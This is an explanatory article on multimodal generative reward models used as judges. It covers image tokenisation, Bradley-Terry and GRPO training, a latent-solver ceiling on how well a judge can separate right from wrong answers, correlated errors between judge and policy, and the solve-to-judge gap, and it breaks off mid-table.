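# Generative reward models and the limits of the multimodal models they are built on

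## How a multimodal model is used to score answers

A generative reward model is a language model that grades the answers of other models. A multimodal one takes an image, a question about the image and one or more candidate answers, writes an assessment of them, and ends with a score or a choice of the better answer. Developers turn that verdict into a number, the reward, and use it to select good answers or to train another model to produce them. They usually use a generative reward model when they have no answer key, because with a key a simple program could do much of the grading. The verdict therefore depends on what the grading model can see in the image and work out for itself, though how closely it depends on these abilities is not settled.

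A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, and sometimes video or audio, along with text. Developers build a grading model, or judge, from a multimodal model, which is called the judge's base model. The model whose answers the judge grades is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. To write text, it picks a token, appends it and repeats the computation. A photograph contains no tokens, so a multimodal model has to create them from the image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on these systems, describes three parts: a visual encoder, a language model,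 and a mechanism that connects them.

The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and converts the pixels of each patch into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that update each vector with information from the others, so the vector for a patch of white porcelain comes to reflect the tap above it and the wall behind it.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen2.5-VL, a common base for judges, processes an image. The model first resizes the image so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels, then divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. An image of 1,120 by 840 pixels yields 80 × 60 = 4,800 patches. A small network called the merger then joins each block of four neighbouring patch vectors and projects the result to the width of a text embedding, which is 3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version. This leaves 1,200 visual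 tokens, each representing a square of 28 by 28 pixels. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which describes the same family of models, these vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token.

Other models compress images more. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages them down to 256 visual tokens. Each token averages sixteen patch vectors and covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. If averaging removes the details that distinguish two small objects inside that square, the language model never receives them.

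Later models keep much of this design. The successor model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) still merges patches in two-by-two groups, but it also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model to preserve finer visual information. The *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026), whose model builds on the later Qwen3.5, describes the same merging and projection.

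The language model receives only the visual tokens, not the pixels, so it cannot recover details that the encoder and merger have lost. The image, the question and the candidate answers are all in one sequence. When a judge states how many objects there are in its assessment of an answer, the probability of that number therefore depends on both the visual tokens and any number already in a candidate answer.

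### Two kinds of reward model

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for every answer the policy produces. For some tasks, a program can supply the score by running code against tests or comparing a result with a known solution. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the reward as a stand-in for the true answer that may come from human annotators, another AI model or fixed rules. Rules work only where solutions are known. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey mostly of text-only work, the main reason to train a reward model is that it can score answers to new questions for which a reference answer doesn't exist or would be too expensive to obtain.

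A scalar reward model outputs one number for an answer and writes no critique. Developers usually build it by removing the output layer that predicts the next token and putting in its place a layer that produces a single value. The literature also calls such models discriminative. They learn from pairs of answers in which an annotator has marked the better one. Write $x$ for the image and question, $y_a$ for the preferred answer, $y_b$ for the other, and $r_\phi$ for the model's score. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, takes the probability that $y_a$ wins to be $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_a) - r_\phi(x,y_b))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the loss that Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, give for the multimodal case:

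$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_a,y_b)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_a) - r_\phi(x,y_b)\big)\right]$$

If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the model assigns it an 88 per cent chance of winning and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is larger. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a single score has no meaning as a grade out of ten.

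A generative reward model keeps the ordinary output layer and produces its verdict as text. In the simplest version, the model reads a prompt, the image, the question and two answers, and predicts one token, A or B. The training loss is the negative log-probability of the correct letter, the same kind of loss used to train language models. More recent judges write their reasoning in one marked section, then give the letter in another. Intermediate forms combine text with a numerical score. In *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) calls models semi-scalar if they have one output for a critique and another for a number. Liu and colleagues describe a text-only judge that reasons about a mathematical solution and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as its score. A person can inspect a written critique, but writing one may not make the verdict more accurate.

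### How developers obtain a verdict

The easiest way to make a multimodal model act as a judge is to prompt it. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a test set for multimodal judges, includes the prompt it used. The prompt presents the image, the question and two answers, and lists four criteria: accuracy with respect to the image, completeness, clarity and relevance. The model must explain its reasoning on each criterion, then name the better answer. This is called reference-free judging because the prompt doesn't include the correct answer.

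The same work contains a second prompt that adds one line giving the correct answer. Li and colleagues used it to have GPT-4o draft labels for reasoning questions, and human annotators then checked the labels. When the prompt supplies the correct answer, much of the judge's task is to compare a candidate against it, whereas the first prompt requires the judge to arrive at something like a solution of its own.

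Fine-tuning changes the base model's parameters. Developers can train the judge on example critiques or with reinforcement learning. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the judge receives one point for following the required output format and another for choosing the answer that annotators preferred. The policy may still be given questions without an answer key, but the judge's own training depends on labelled comparisons, which are scarce for images.

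A prompted or fine-tuned judge can score one answer at a time (pointwise) or compare two (pairwise). Pointwise scoring is convenient because it gives each answer its own number. Pairwise comparison only requires the judge to find a difference between two answers, which may be easier, but their order can affect the result. Li and colleagues therefore shuffled the order and took a majority vote over five runs. They also compared two versions of LLaVA-Critic, a fine-tuned judge, on items where they could extract usable scores. The pointwise version was right on 52.9 per cent and the pairwise version on 47.4 per cent, although the pairwise version did better on reasoning questions. These results cover one judge on one test set, which is too little evidence to settle which format is better.

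### What the verdict is used for

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to the same question and the developer keeps the one that the judge ranks highest. This does not change the policy. Li and colleagues drew eight answers per question from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, on MMMU-Pro, a set of image-based questions from many academic disciplines. With GPT-4o choosing among the eight, accuracy rose from 35.7 to 52.5 per cent. Selection cannot produce a correct answer if none of the policy's N answers is correct.

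Verdicts can also serve as preference labels. The judge marks the better answer in each of a large number of pairs, a job that human annotators would otherwise do. Developers then train a scalar reward model on the labels, or train the policy on them directly with a method such as direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The labels stay fixed once the judge has written them, so its mistakes remain in the training data.

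The remaining use is reinforcement learning, in which the judge grades fresh answers while the policy is learning. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and the judge gives each one a reward $R_i$. With $\mu_R$ for the mean of the rewards in the group and $\sigma_R$ for their standard deviation, the advantage of answer $i$ is

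$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

The update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable. It also clips the size of each change and penalises the policy for drifting far from a reference copy of itself. PPO, an older algorithm, needs another model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory. Suppose the judge accepts one answer out of four, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four receive the same reward, the advantages are zero and the judge's scores do not affect the update. A judge does harm when it scores a wrong answer above a right one, but not when it overrates every answer by the same amount,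 because subtracting the mean removes the excess.

### The public restroom

Li and colleagues open with such a case. The image shows a public restroom, and the question is how many sinks and mirrors there are. One candidate answer correctly gives three sinks and three mirrors in a single plain sentence. The other gives two sinks and four mirrors, and adds sensor taps and a matching set of hand dryers.

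Three judges picked the wrong answer. Qwen2-VL-7B gave as its reason that the image contains two sinks and four mirrors. Llama-3.2-90B called the wrong answer an accurate description that covers every part of the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet said the wrong answer had the correct count and praised its additional details about the room. All three models are from 2024, and the example is deliberately hard because Li and colleagues kept only pairs of this type that a set of small models consistently misjudged. Qwen2-VL-7B was in that set, so its failure is unsurprising and less informative than those of the two stronger models.

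A reference-free judge has to complete four steps, and a fault at any of them could produce the same wrong choice, so we cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether the judges are unable to count sinks.

**Seeing.** The visual tokens have to represent the sinks and mirrors as separate objects, and the language model has to identify them from those tokens. If the encoder and merger blur two adjoining basins into one, or the language model mistakes a reflection for another fixture, every later step builds on that error.

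**Working out the answer.** The judge has to use what is in the image to work out an answer to the question. For the restroom item, this takes little more than addition. Another item from the same test set asks for the height of a flagpole, which the judge has to calculate after reading the image.

If the judge arrives at three and three, it still has to compare each candidate with that result and give any mismatch its proper weight. The taps and dryers could plausibly cause trouble here, since the prompt asks for completeness as well as accuracy and the wrong answer is the fuller one. A judge may also skip the earlier steps, take the count from a candidate and declare it accurate. The printed critiques are consistent with this, since none of them contains a count that differs from the one in the wrong answer, but they are equally consistent with a judge that did its own count and made a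 mistake.

**Stating the verdict.** The verdict in the final line has to agree with the assessment above it. A judge can argue for one answer and then name the other, particularly when the answers are labeled only "Answer 1" and "Answer 2" and their order changes from run to run. The annotation guidelines of Li and colleagues have a category that includes judges mistaking one response for the other.

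In this example, an answer key would spare the judge most of the work of seeing and working out the answer. With "three sinks and three mirrors" in the prompt, the judge could reject the wrong count without looking at the photograph, though it could still make a mistake in the comparison or the final line. Without a key, one can still ask the model the question directly, without showing it the candidate answers. If it replies "three and three" but then approves "two and four", it had the ability it needed but did not apply it when grading. If it replies "two and four", the error arises in seeing the photograph or working out the answer, and rewording the grading criteria is unlikely to help.

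A judge's mistake has the same effect on a policy in training whatever its source. If the policy writes the correct count three times and the wrong one once, and the judge accepts only the wrong one, the wrong answer receives the advantage of 1.73 and the update makes it more likely. The source does matter a great deal to anyone trying to repair the judge. The research suggests three views of where the main limit lies, and several papers support more than one. The first is that a judge's ability to see and solve limits how well it can grade, so better judges require better base models. The second is that judges often have the ability to reach the right verdict but fail to use it when shown a candidate answer. The third is that judging is a separate skill, which training can improve even when the model gets no better at answering the questions itself.

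## The view that a judge can grade only what it can see and solve

On the first view, a judge without an answer key can grade an answer only against its own attempt at the question, so a model that misreads a chart will also misjudge other models' readings of it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the most exact version of this view in *Competence, Not Accuracy*. They derive a formula that relates how often a judge can answer the questions itself to how well its scores can separate right answers from wrong ones. Their experiments use only text, but the formula also applies to image questions, where the judge's own attempt includes looking at the image.

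### The latent-solver model

Chen and colleagues treat the judge as a latent solver, a model that works out an answer of its own whether or not that answer appears in its critique. They make three assumptions:

1. The judge reaches its own answer independently of the candidate answer, and is right with probability $c$, which they call its competence.
2. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to have picked any of the wrong answers. A question with $k$ possible answers has $k-1$ of these.
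3. The judge gives the candidate a score of 1 if it matches the judge's own answer and 0 if it doesn't.

The formula predicts the judge's discriminability, which is how well its scores separate correct from incorrect answers. The measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

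A correct candidate matches the judge's own answer whenever the judge is right, so the judge accepts it with probability $t = c$. To accept a wrong candidate, the judge must itself be wrong, which has probability $1-c$, and must also have landed on that particular wrong answer, which has probability $1/(k-1)$. It therefore accepts a wrong candidate with probability $f = (1-c)/(k-1)$. The correct answer scores higher with probability $t(1-f)$, and the two scores tie with probability $tf + (1-t)(1-f)$. Adding the first expression to half of the second gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+t-f)$, and substituting for $t$ and $f$ and simplifying gives

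$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}$$

A judge that answers 62.6 per cent of four-option questions correctly therefore has a predicted AUC of 0.5 + 1.504/6, or about 0.751. It would rank a right answer above a wrong one about three times in four.

The AUC exceeds 0.5 only if $c > 1/k$, where $1/k$ is the success rate of blind guessing. A judge that gets 25 per cent of four-option questions right therefore provides no more information about the candidates than a coin toss.

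The predicted AUC also rises with the number of possible answers, $k$. As $k$ grows, two wrong answers become less likely to coincide, and the AUC approaches $(1+c)/2$, the limit for free-text answers. A judge with a competence of 0.6 has a predicted AUC of 0.60 on yes-or-no questions, 0.73 with four options and 0.80 in free text. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a judge that gets the question wrong always approves that answer. In free text, a judge that gets the question wrong will still usually reject another wrong answer, but only because it differs from the judge's own.

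The formula's single term for competence doesn't distinguish seeing from reasoning. As an illustration that is not from Chen and colleagues, let $c$ be the chance of reading an image correctly multiplied by the chance of reasoning correctly from that reading. A judge that reads 80 per cent of images correctly and reasons correctly 90 per cent of the time has a competence of 0.72 and, on four-option questions, an AUC of about 0.81. If it reads only half of the images correctly, its competence falls to 0.45 and its AUC to about 0.63. Perfect reasoning would then raise the AUC only to 0.67. The multiplication ignores lucky guesses, and a real model's errors in seeing and reasoning may well be related, but the example shows how misreading images could hold back a judge that reasons well.

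### Why the formula is a ceiling

Real judges depart from the three assumptions, and Chen and colleagues argue that the likely departures lower the AUC. One is noise, since a judge may reach the right answer but then make a mistake when it compares the candidates or writes down the verdict. Chen and colleagues prove that random noise in the scores, if it is unrelated to whether the answer is correct, moves the AUC towards 0.5 but never past it.

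This ceiling applies only to a judge that commits to one answer. Suppose that on some question a judge picks the right option 40 per cent of the time and each of three wrong options 20 per cent of the time. If it commits to one attempt, the formula gives an AUC of 0.60. If its score were instead its probability for the candidate answer, the right option would get 0.4 and every wrong one 0.2, which would separate right from wrong perfectly on that question. Averaging many runs of the same judge has a similar effect. So for a judge with finely graded scores, the relevant accuracy is closer to what it could achieve by voting among many attempts than to its accuracy on one.

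The more serious departure is shared error, a mistake that judge and policy both make. The second assumption spreads the judge's mistakes evenly over the wrong answers, but some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Write $r$ for the probability that the judge's own answer matches a wrong candidate. The formula then becomes

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + c - r}{2}$$

With $c = 0.6$ and four options, evenly spread mistakes give $r = 0.4/3$, or about 0.13, and an AUC of 0.73. If the judge's mistakes always match the policy's, $r$ rises to 0.4 and the AUC falls to 0.60. In that worst case, $r = 1-c$ and the AUC equals $c$. A judge with a competence of 0.45 would then have an AUC of 0.45 and do worse than chance, even though it is well above the 25 per cent floor. Clearing the floor is therefore necessary for useful grading but not sufficient.

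A judge is especially likely to miss a policy's mistakes when the two share a base model, because they have the same encoder, the same merger and most of the same training. Suppose an image shows three sinks and the encoder blurs two adjoining ones into one. The policy will count two sinks, and the judge will also count two and reward the wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on text questions. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if mistakes were spread evenly. For a Llama model with vision and a related text-only Llama model, the figure was 97 per cent. In the example above, 60 per cent agreement would make $r$ about 0.24 and the AUC 0.68, and 97 per cent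 would lower the AUC to 0.61. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the judge errs no more often than usual on questions the policy got wrong, whereas hard questions tend to be hard for both.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more on their mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Better base models should raise $c$, but some of the benefit may be lost because the models agree more often on the mistakes that remain.

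Some evidence on images supports the same conclusion. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the region of an image that a question asked about and measured how much a model's next-token probabilities changed. Six models tended to ignore the blur on the same questions. The rank correlation averaged 0.51 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.37 for pairs from different families. Zhang also shows six examples in which three models all gave a wrong answer with more than 99 per cent confidence. Models that ignore the same evidence don't necessarily give the same wrong answer, but if a question has only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must agree.

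*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a test of 14 multimodal judges. One of them, GPT-5.4 mini, also wrote all the candidate answers. It rejected only 17.7 per cent of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of the 14, although it answered 52.2 per cent of the questions correctly itself, almost exactly the average. This was partly because it was lenient, since it also rejected few correct answers. But even after allowing for that, it was worse than average at telling right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect of a model grading its own mistakes.

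Using one or more judges from other model families helps only partly. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, compared text-only judges from four laboratories on trivia questions. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 per cent of cases. Some of that overlap would occur by chance because strict judges reject many answers, but a majority vote of five judges still rejected ten or eleven of the same twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The ten judges therefore provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, according to the standard formula for equally correlated votes, 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21).

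### The offline tests

Chen and colleagues tested the model in a setting where an optimiser repeatedly rewrites a document of instructions for a language model and keeps a new version only if it scores better. A program scored the answers against an answer key. The researchers also recorded a judge's scores for the same answers, but did not use them to decide which versions to keep. Claude Haiku wrote the answers. Claude Sonnet was the main judge, and Haiku was a second judge.

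They used 210 answers to five-option questions in research mathematics, 360 free-text answers to factual questions, and 198 answers from GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option questions in graduate-level science. To measure competence, they had each judge answer the questions itself and counted an unfinished attempt as a failure. Sonnet scored 62.6 per cent on GPQA-Diamond by this measure, but 84.0 per cent on the questions it finished. Models tend to reach their output limit on questions they can't solve, so published accuracies that leave out unfinished attempts overstate competence.

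Question difficulty can also distort the comparison. A policy answers easy questions correctly more often than hard ones, so a judge that approves any answer to an easy-looking question will score correct answers higher on average without checking them. Chen and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers to the same question where they could. On the factual questions, this lowered Sonnet's AUC from 0.855 to 0.735. For GPQA-Diamond, they had only one answer per question, so they pooled the questions.

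| Task | Judge | Competence | Predicted ceiling | Observed AUC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 | Same question |
| Factual questions | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 | Same question |
| Factual questions | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 | Same question |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 | Pooled |
| GPQA-Diamond | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 | Pooled |

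Four of the five results are below the predicted ceiling. The most informative result is in mathematics, where Sonnet's competence was close to the guessing rate of 0.2 and its scores carried no usable signal.

The exception is Haiku on GPQA-Diamond, which exceeded its ceiling by 0.10. Chen and colleagues think that pooling the questions probably inflated the observed AUC, and that Haiku may also have been more competent as a judge than as a solver because it could work from the candidate's reasoning. They suggest that a competence of 0.66 while grading would remove the violation, but their formula gives a ceiling of only 0.77 for that value. Removing the violation would take a competence of about 0.69, well above the 0.54 they measured. Greater competence as a judge is therefore a less plausible explanation on its own.

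On factual questions, Haiku solved more than Sonnet did but was worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so competence alone doesn't determine which judge grades better. Haiku was grading its own answers. Its AUC of 0.634 is almost exactly its competence of 0.633, which is what the formula predicts when a judge repeats the policy's mistake every time it is wrong. Noise in the scores could have lowered the AUC by the same amount, so the match at most suggests that Haiku repeated its own mistakes.

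Chen and colleagues then ran four more judges: DeepSeek-8B, Qwen-7B, MiMo-7B and DeepSeek-V4-flash. On mathematics, the judges solved between 8 and 21 per cent of the questions and had AUCs from 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions, they solved between 33 and 80 per cent and had AUCs from 0.67 to 0.80. Comparing V4-flash with itself gives the clearest contrast because the judge stays the same. It solved 73 per cent of GPQA-Diamond and had an AUC of 0.76, but on mathematics it solved 8 per cent and had an AUC of 0.31, with three-quarters of the questions left unfinished. MiMo-7B's results show that clearing the floor isn't sufficient. It solved 42 per cent of GPQA-Diamond, well above the guessing rate, but had an AUC of 0.47.

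These twelve results support the general pattern better than they support the exact formula. Four of the twelve AUCs exceed the ceiling that the formula gives for the judge's competence. Two of those are on factual questions, where pooling had inflated the main judges' AUCs by 0.12 to 0.19, enough to account for the excess. The other two are small samples close to the guessing rate. Chen and colleagues had not kept the individual scores for these judges, so they could not repeat the comparison within questions. An upper bound is also easy to satisfy, since any sufficiently bad judge will fall below it. The tests do show that judges near the floor were useless on these tasks, and that a judge's ability to grade can collapse when it moves from a subject it knows to one it doesn't.

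### Errors that a model cannot repair

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reached a similar result using a different method, also with text only. They took a strong model's answers to difficult questions, mostly in software, mathematics and logic, and planted one error in each, such as a reversed comparison or a missing step. Models then revised the faulty answers, once with simulated user feedback explaining how to fix the error and once without it. Gemini-3-Flash removed the error in 86.3 per cent of cases without feedback and 95.6 per cent with it.

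They next had Gemini-3-Flash judge pairs of revisions written by a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In each pair, only one revision had removed the error. Gemini-3-Flash preferred that revision 87.7 per cent of the time when it had been able to repair the original answer unaided, but only 72.2 per cent of the time when it had needed the feedback. Using the smaller model's revisions was sensible, because otherwise the answers Gemini-3-Flash compared would have depended on whether it could repair the original itself.

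The 15.5-point gap supports the view that a model judges less well where it solves less well. But a model can sometimes judge corrections to errors it can't repair, since the judge still picked the right revision in nearly three-quarters of those pairs. A model shown both versions may recognise a correction that it would not have produced itself. Some errors are also harder to notice than others, which would make both repair and judging less accurate without one causing the other.

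A stronger judge helped on pairs built from Qwen3-8B's revisions but not on pairs from Gemini-3-Flash. Qwen3-8B chose correctly in 67.6 per cent of the pairs built from its own revisions, and Gemini-3.1-Pro in 80.8 per cent of the same pairs. On pairs from Gemini-3-Flash that contained an error it could not repair alone, Gemini-3-Flash was right 54.4 per cent of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 54.6 per cent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the smaller gap in ability between the two Gemini models. Blind spots common to the Gemini family could be another reason.

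### When checking is easier than solving

One objection to this view is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding the factors of a large number may take years, but multiplying them together to check them takes almost no time. If grading is similar, a judge could be much better at it than its own answers suggest.

Chen and colleagues accept the point and restrict the model to tasks with a single correct answer, which the judge grades without a rubric or outside evidence. They also accept that the model underrates judges wherever a quick local check exists, such as looking at the units of a result or at one step of a proof. For example, a judge can reject a flagpole height of 40 centimetres without calculating anything. In the formula, such a check lowers $r$, the rate at which the judge approves wrong answers, but does not change $c$. With $c = 0.6$, removing every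 wrong approval would raise the AUC from 0.73 to 0.80. To raise it further, the judge needs a check that also confirms correct answers it could not have reached itself.

Such checks seem to be more common for some tasks than for others. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a text-only work, describes models as robustly better at checking facts than at producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the training data. It also discusses earlier work in which models were better at generating than at verifying on other tasks.

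For images, simple checks work best for testing whether an object is present. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) give the example of LLaVA-v1.5, an older and fairly small model, which described a living room and mentioned a potted plant that wasn't there. When they asked the same model whether the image contained a potted plant, it answered no. They checked 100 such short questions by hand and found that the model's "no" answers were right 94 per cent of the time about whether an object was present, 80 per cent about attributes and 77 per cent about relations between objects. A judge could break a long description into separate claims and check them one by one, and it might catch errors that it would have made in a description of its own.

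In this example, the judge still answers a question about the image, but a much easier one than the original task. The latent-solver model's formula can still apply to each claim if competence means the chance of answering that easier question correctly. But we can't use a judge's accuracy at the original task as a shortcut for predicting its quality as a judge.

A candidate answer doesn't make counting any easier. To decide whether a room has three sinks, a judge has to count them. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which five models had to count animals' legs in images edited to give birds three legs and mammals five. They were right 2.12 per cent of the time on average, because they mostly relied on prior knowledge about animals instead of inspecting the legs. A judge built on such a model would probably approve the answer "two" for a three-legged bird,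 because it would have made the same mistake.

It is also doubtful that checking is easier than solving in image-based mathematics, at least for small models. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) drew four or eight answers per question from each of five models trained with reinforcement learning. They then either took the most common answer or asked the model to choose the best of its own answers. Across two test sets, the most common answer was more accurate in 19 of 20 comparisons. The vote draws on several attempts at a solution and the choice on a single judgement, so the comparison doesn't purely test checking against solving. But on geometry questions, VLAA-Thinker-3B scored 44.2 per cent when it wrote just one answer and 27.5 per cent when it chose among several. Wu and colleagues explain that the two VLAA models tended to solve the question again when prompted to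 choose a response. The behaviour of those two models largely fits the latent-solver model.

### Fourteen judges on images

Cai and colleagues collected their data for another purpose, but the data allow a rough test of the ceiling for images. They gave their 14 judges 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. Of the candidate answers, 84 were right and 96 were wrong. The judges also answered the questions themselves and averaged 52.1 per cent accuracy.

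When the candidate answers came without any explanation, the judges accepted on average 76.7 per cent of the right ones and 57.6 per cent of the wrong ones. Their average AUC was about 0.60, treating each verdict as a score of 1 or 0. The free-text ceiling for their average competence is 0.76, and all 14 judges were below their own ceilings. This is again a weak test, because the ceiling is most generous for free text. The ranking of the judges is more informative. The four that answered the questions most accurately also separated right from wrong answers best. Among the other ten, accuracy and separation were only loosely related. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, answered 42.8 per cent of the questions correctly but separated the answers better than GPT-5.4 mini, which answered 52.2 per cent correctly.

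The latent-solver model also predicts that a judge will reject wrong answers at least as often as it can solve the questions, because a judge that knows the correct answer should reject every wrong one. The judges that Cai and colleagues tested fell short of this on 70 easy questions paired with deliberately wrong answers. On average, they solved 93.2 per cent of the questions but rejected only 84 per cent of the wrong answers. They accepted 16 per cent of the wrong answers but failed on fewer than 7 per cent of the questions, so in at least 9 per cent of cases a judge approved an answer that contradicted the one it gave when asked the question directly.

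## The view that judges have the ability but do not use it

On the second view, many grading errors come from lapses like those of Cai and colleagues' judges, which approved answers that contradicted their own. A stronger base model would then be an indirect remedy, since judges already have the ability to grade correctly.

### Solved but misjudged

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, named this failure the solve-to-judge gap and measured it on text-only questions. They tested twelve judges, each with 7 or 32 billion parameters, on questions from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MATH (mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each judge answered the questions itself. It also saw each question with two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, and picked the one it considered better. Write $s=1$ if the judge solved the question and $j=0$ if it picked the wrong candidate.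 The gap is

$$P(j=0 \mid s=1) = \frac{\text{questions solved but misjudged}}{\text{questions solved}}$$

A judge that always applied its own correct solution would have a gap of zero, and one that guessed at random would have a gap of 50 per cent. Averaged over the three sets, the gaps ranged from 13.9 per cent for the best judge to 37.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model that Sun and colleagues prompted to act as a judge.

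In one of their examples of such a failure, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y = 3f(2x) + 1$, and the task is to find a point that must lie on the graph of $y = f(x)$ and add up its coordinates. Substituting gives $f(8) = 2$, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this correctly by itself, but as a judge it approved a candidate that had halved the 4 instead of doubling it, and it marked the correct point (8, 2) as an error.

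The same experiment supports the first view. The three judges that solved about half of the questions picked the right candidate 60 to 64 per cent of the time, and the three that solved more than 80 per cent did so 79 to 82 per cent of the time. When Sun and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter judges reached between 92.6 and 96.5 per cent. They describe this as convergence at about 95 per cent and conclude that solving is the bottleneck. This description fits the smaller judges less well, since they reached only 82.6 to 91.5 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct misjudged about 17 per cent of the pairs even with the correct answer in the prompt. Some of its failures therefore came from comparing the candidates or stating the verdict, and better solving would not have prevented them.

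The results for that model on MATH are the best evidence for the second view. It solved 66.0 per cent of the problems, judged 66.8 per cent of the pairs correctly and misjudged 33.7 per cent of the pairs whose problems it had solved. These figures imply that it judged about 66 per cent of pairs correctly when it had solved the problem and about 68 per cent when it had not, so being able to solve a problem apparently did not help it judge answers to that problem.

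Elsewhere the gap probably overstates how much ability goes unused, because models solved some of the questions by lucky guesses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 32.0 per cent of GPQA, where guessing among four options gives 25 per cent. Suppose it knew the answer to 9 per cent and guessed the rest. About 70 per cent of its correct answers would then be luck. If it also guessed when judging those questions, it would show a gap of about 35 per cent while using everything it knew, compared with the measured gap of 44.5 per cent. Guessing affects MATH less because its answers are hard to guess. Sun and colleagues also sampled the models' outputs with some randomness, so a model that solved a problem once might have failed on a second attempt. Having each model solve every question twice would have shown how much of the gap is ordinary inconsistency.

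### What closing the gap would be worth

An invented example shows why the distinction matters to a developer. Suppose a model solves 70 per cent of questions, misjudges 25 per cent of those it solves, and guesses between two candidates on the rest. Write $p$ for the share it solves and $g$ for the gap. Its judging accuracy is

$$p(1-g) + \frac{1-p}{2} = 0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.675$$

If a better base model solves 80 per cent and the gap stays the same, judging accuracy rises only to 70 per cent. If the developer instead keeps the original model and cuts the gap to 10 per cent, accuracy rises to 78 per cent. Extra solving ability adds little accuracy because the judge fails to use a quarter of it, and would be right half the time by guessing without it. With a gap of 50 per cent, extra solving ability would not raise accuracy at all.

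In practice, $p$ and $g$ usually change together. The judges with the smallest gaps in Sun and colleagues' experiment were also among the best solvers, so a better base model usually brings a smaller gap. But the gap can shrink without any gain in solving. Other developers trained the judges RM-R1 and RRM from the same 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. All three models solved about 70 per cent of the questions, but the original model judged 64.2 per cent of the pairs correctly, while the two trained judges reached 69.2 and 69.5 per cent.

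### Rewarding the judge for solving first

Sun and colleagues then tried to close the gap through training. They prompt the judge to solve the question, write down its answer, use that answer to evaluate the two candidates, and name the better one. The judge receives half a point for a correct answer and half a point for a correct verdict. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, which have no single correct answer, a separate scalar reward model scores the judge's own response and both candidates. The judge earns the first half-point if its response scores closer to the better candidate than to the worse one. If the scalar model ranks the candidates in the wrong order, Sun and colleagues reward only the verdict.

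They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs with a variant of GRPO, then repeated the training using only one half of the reward at a time. The accuracies below were measured on a wider range of questions with checkable answers than the gaps were.

| Reward | Judging accuracy (%) | Solve-to-judge gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 | 37.3 |
| Own solution only | 53.4 | 44.5 |
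| Verdict only | 62.5 | 30.4 |
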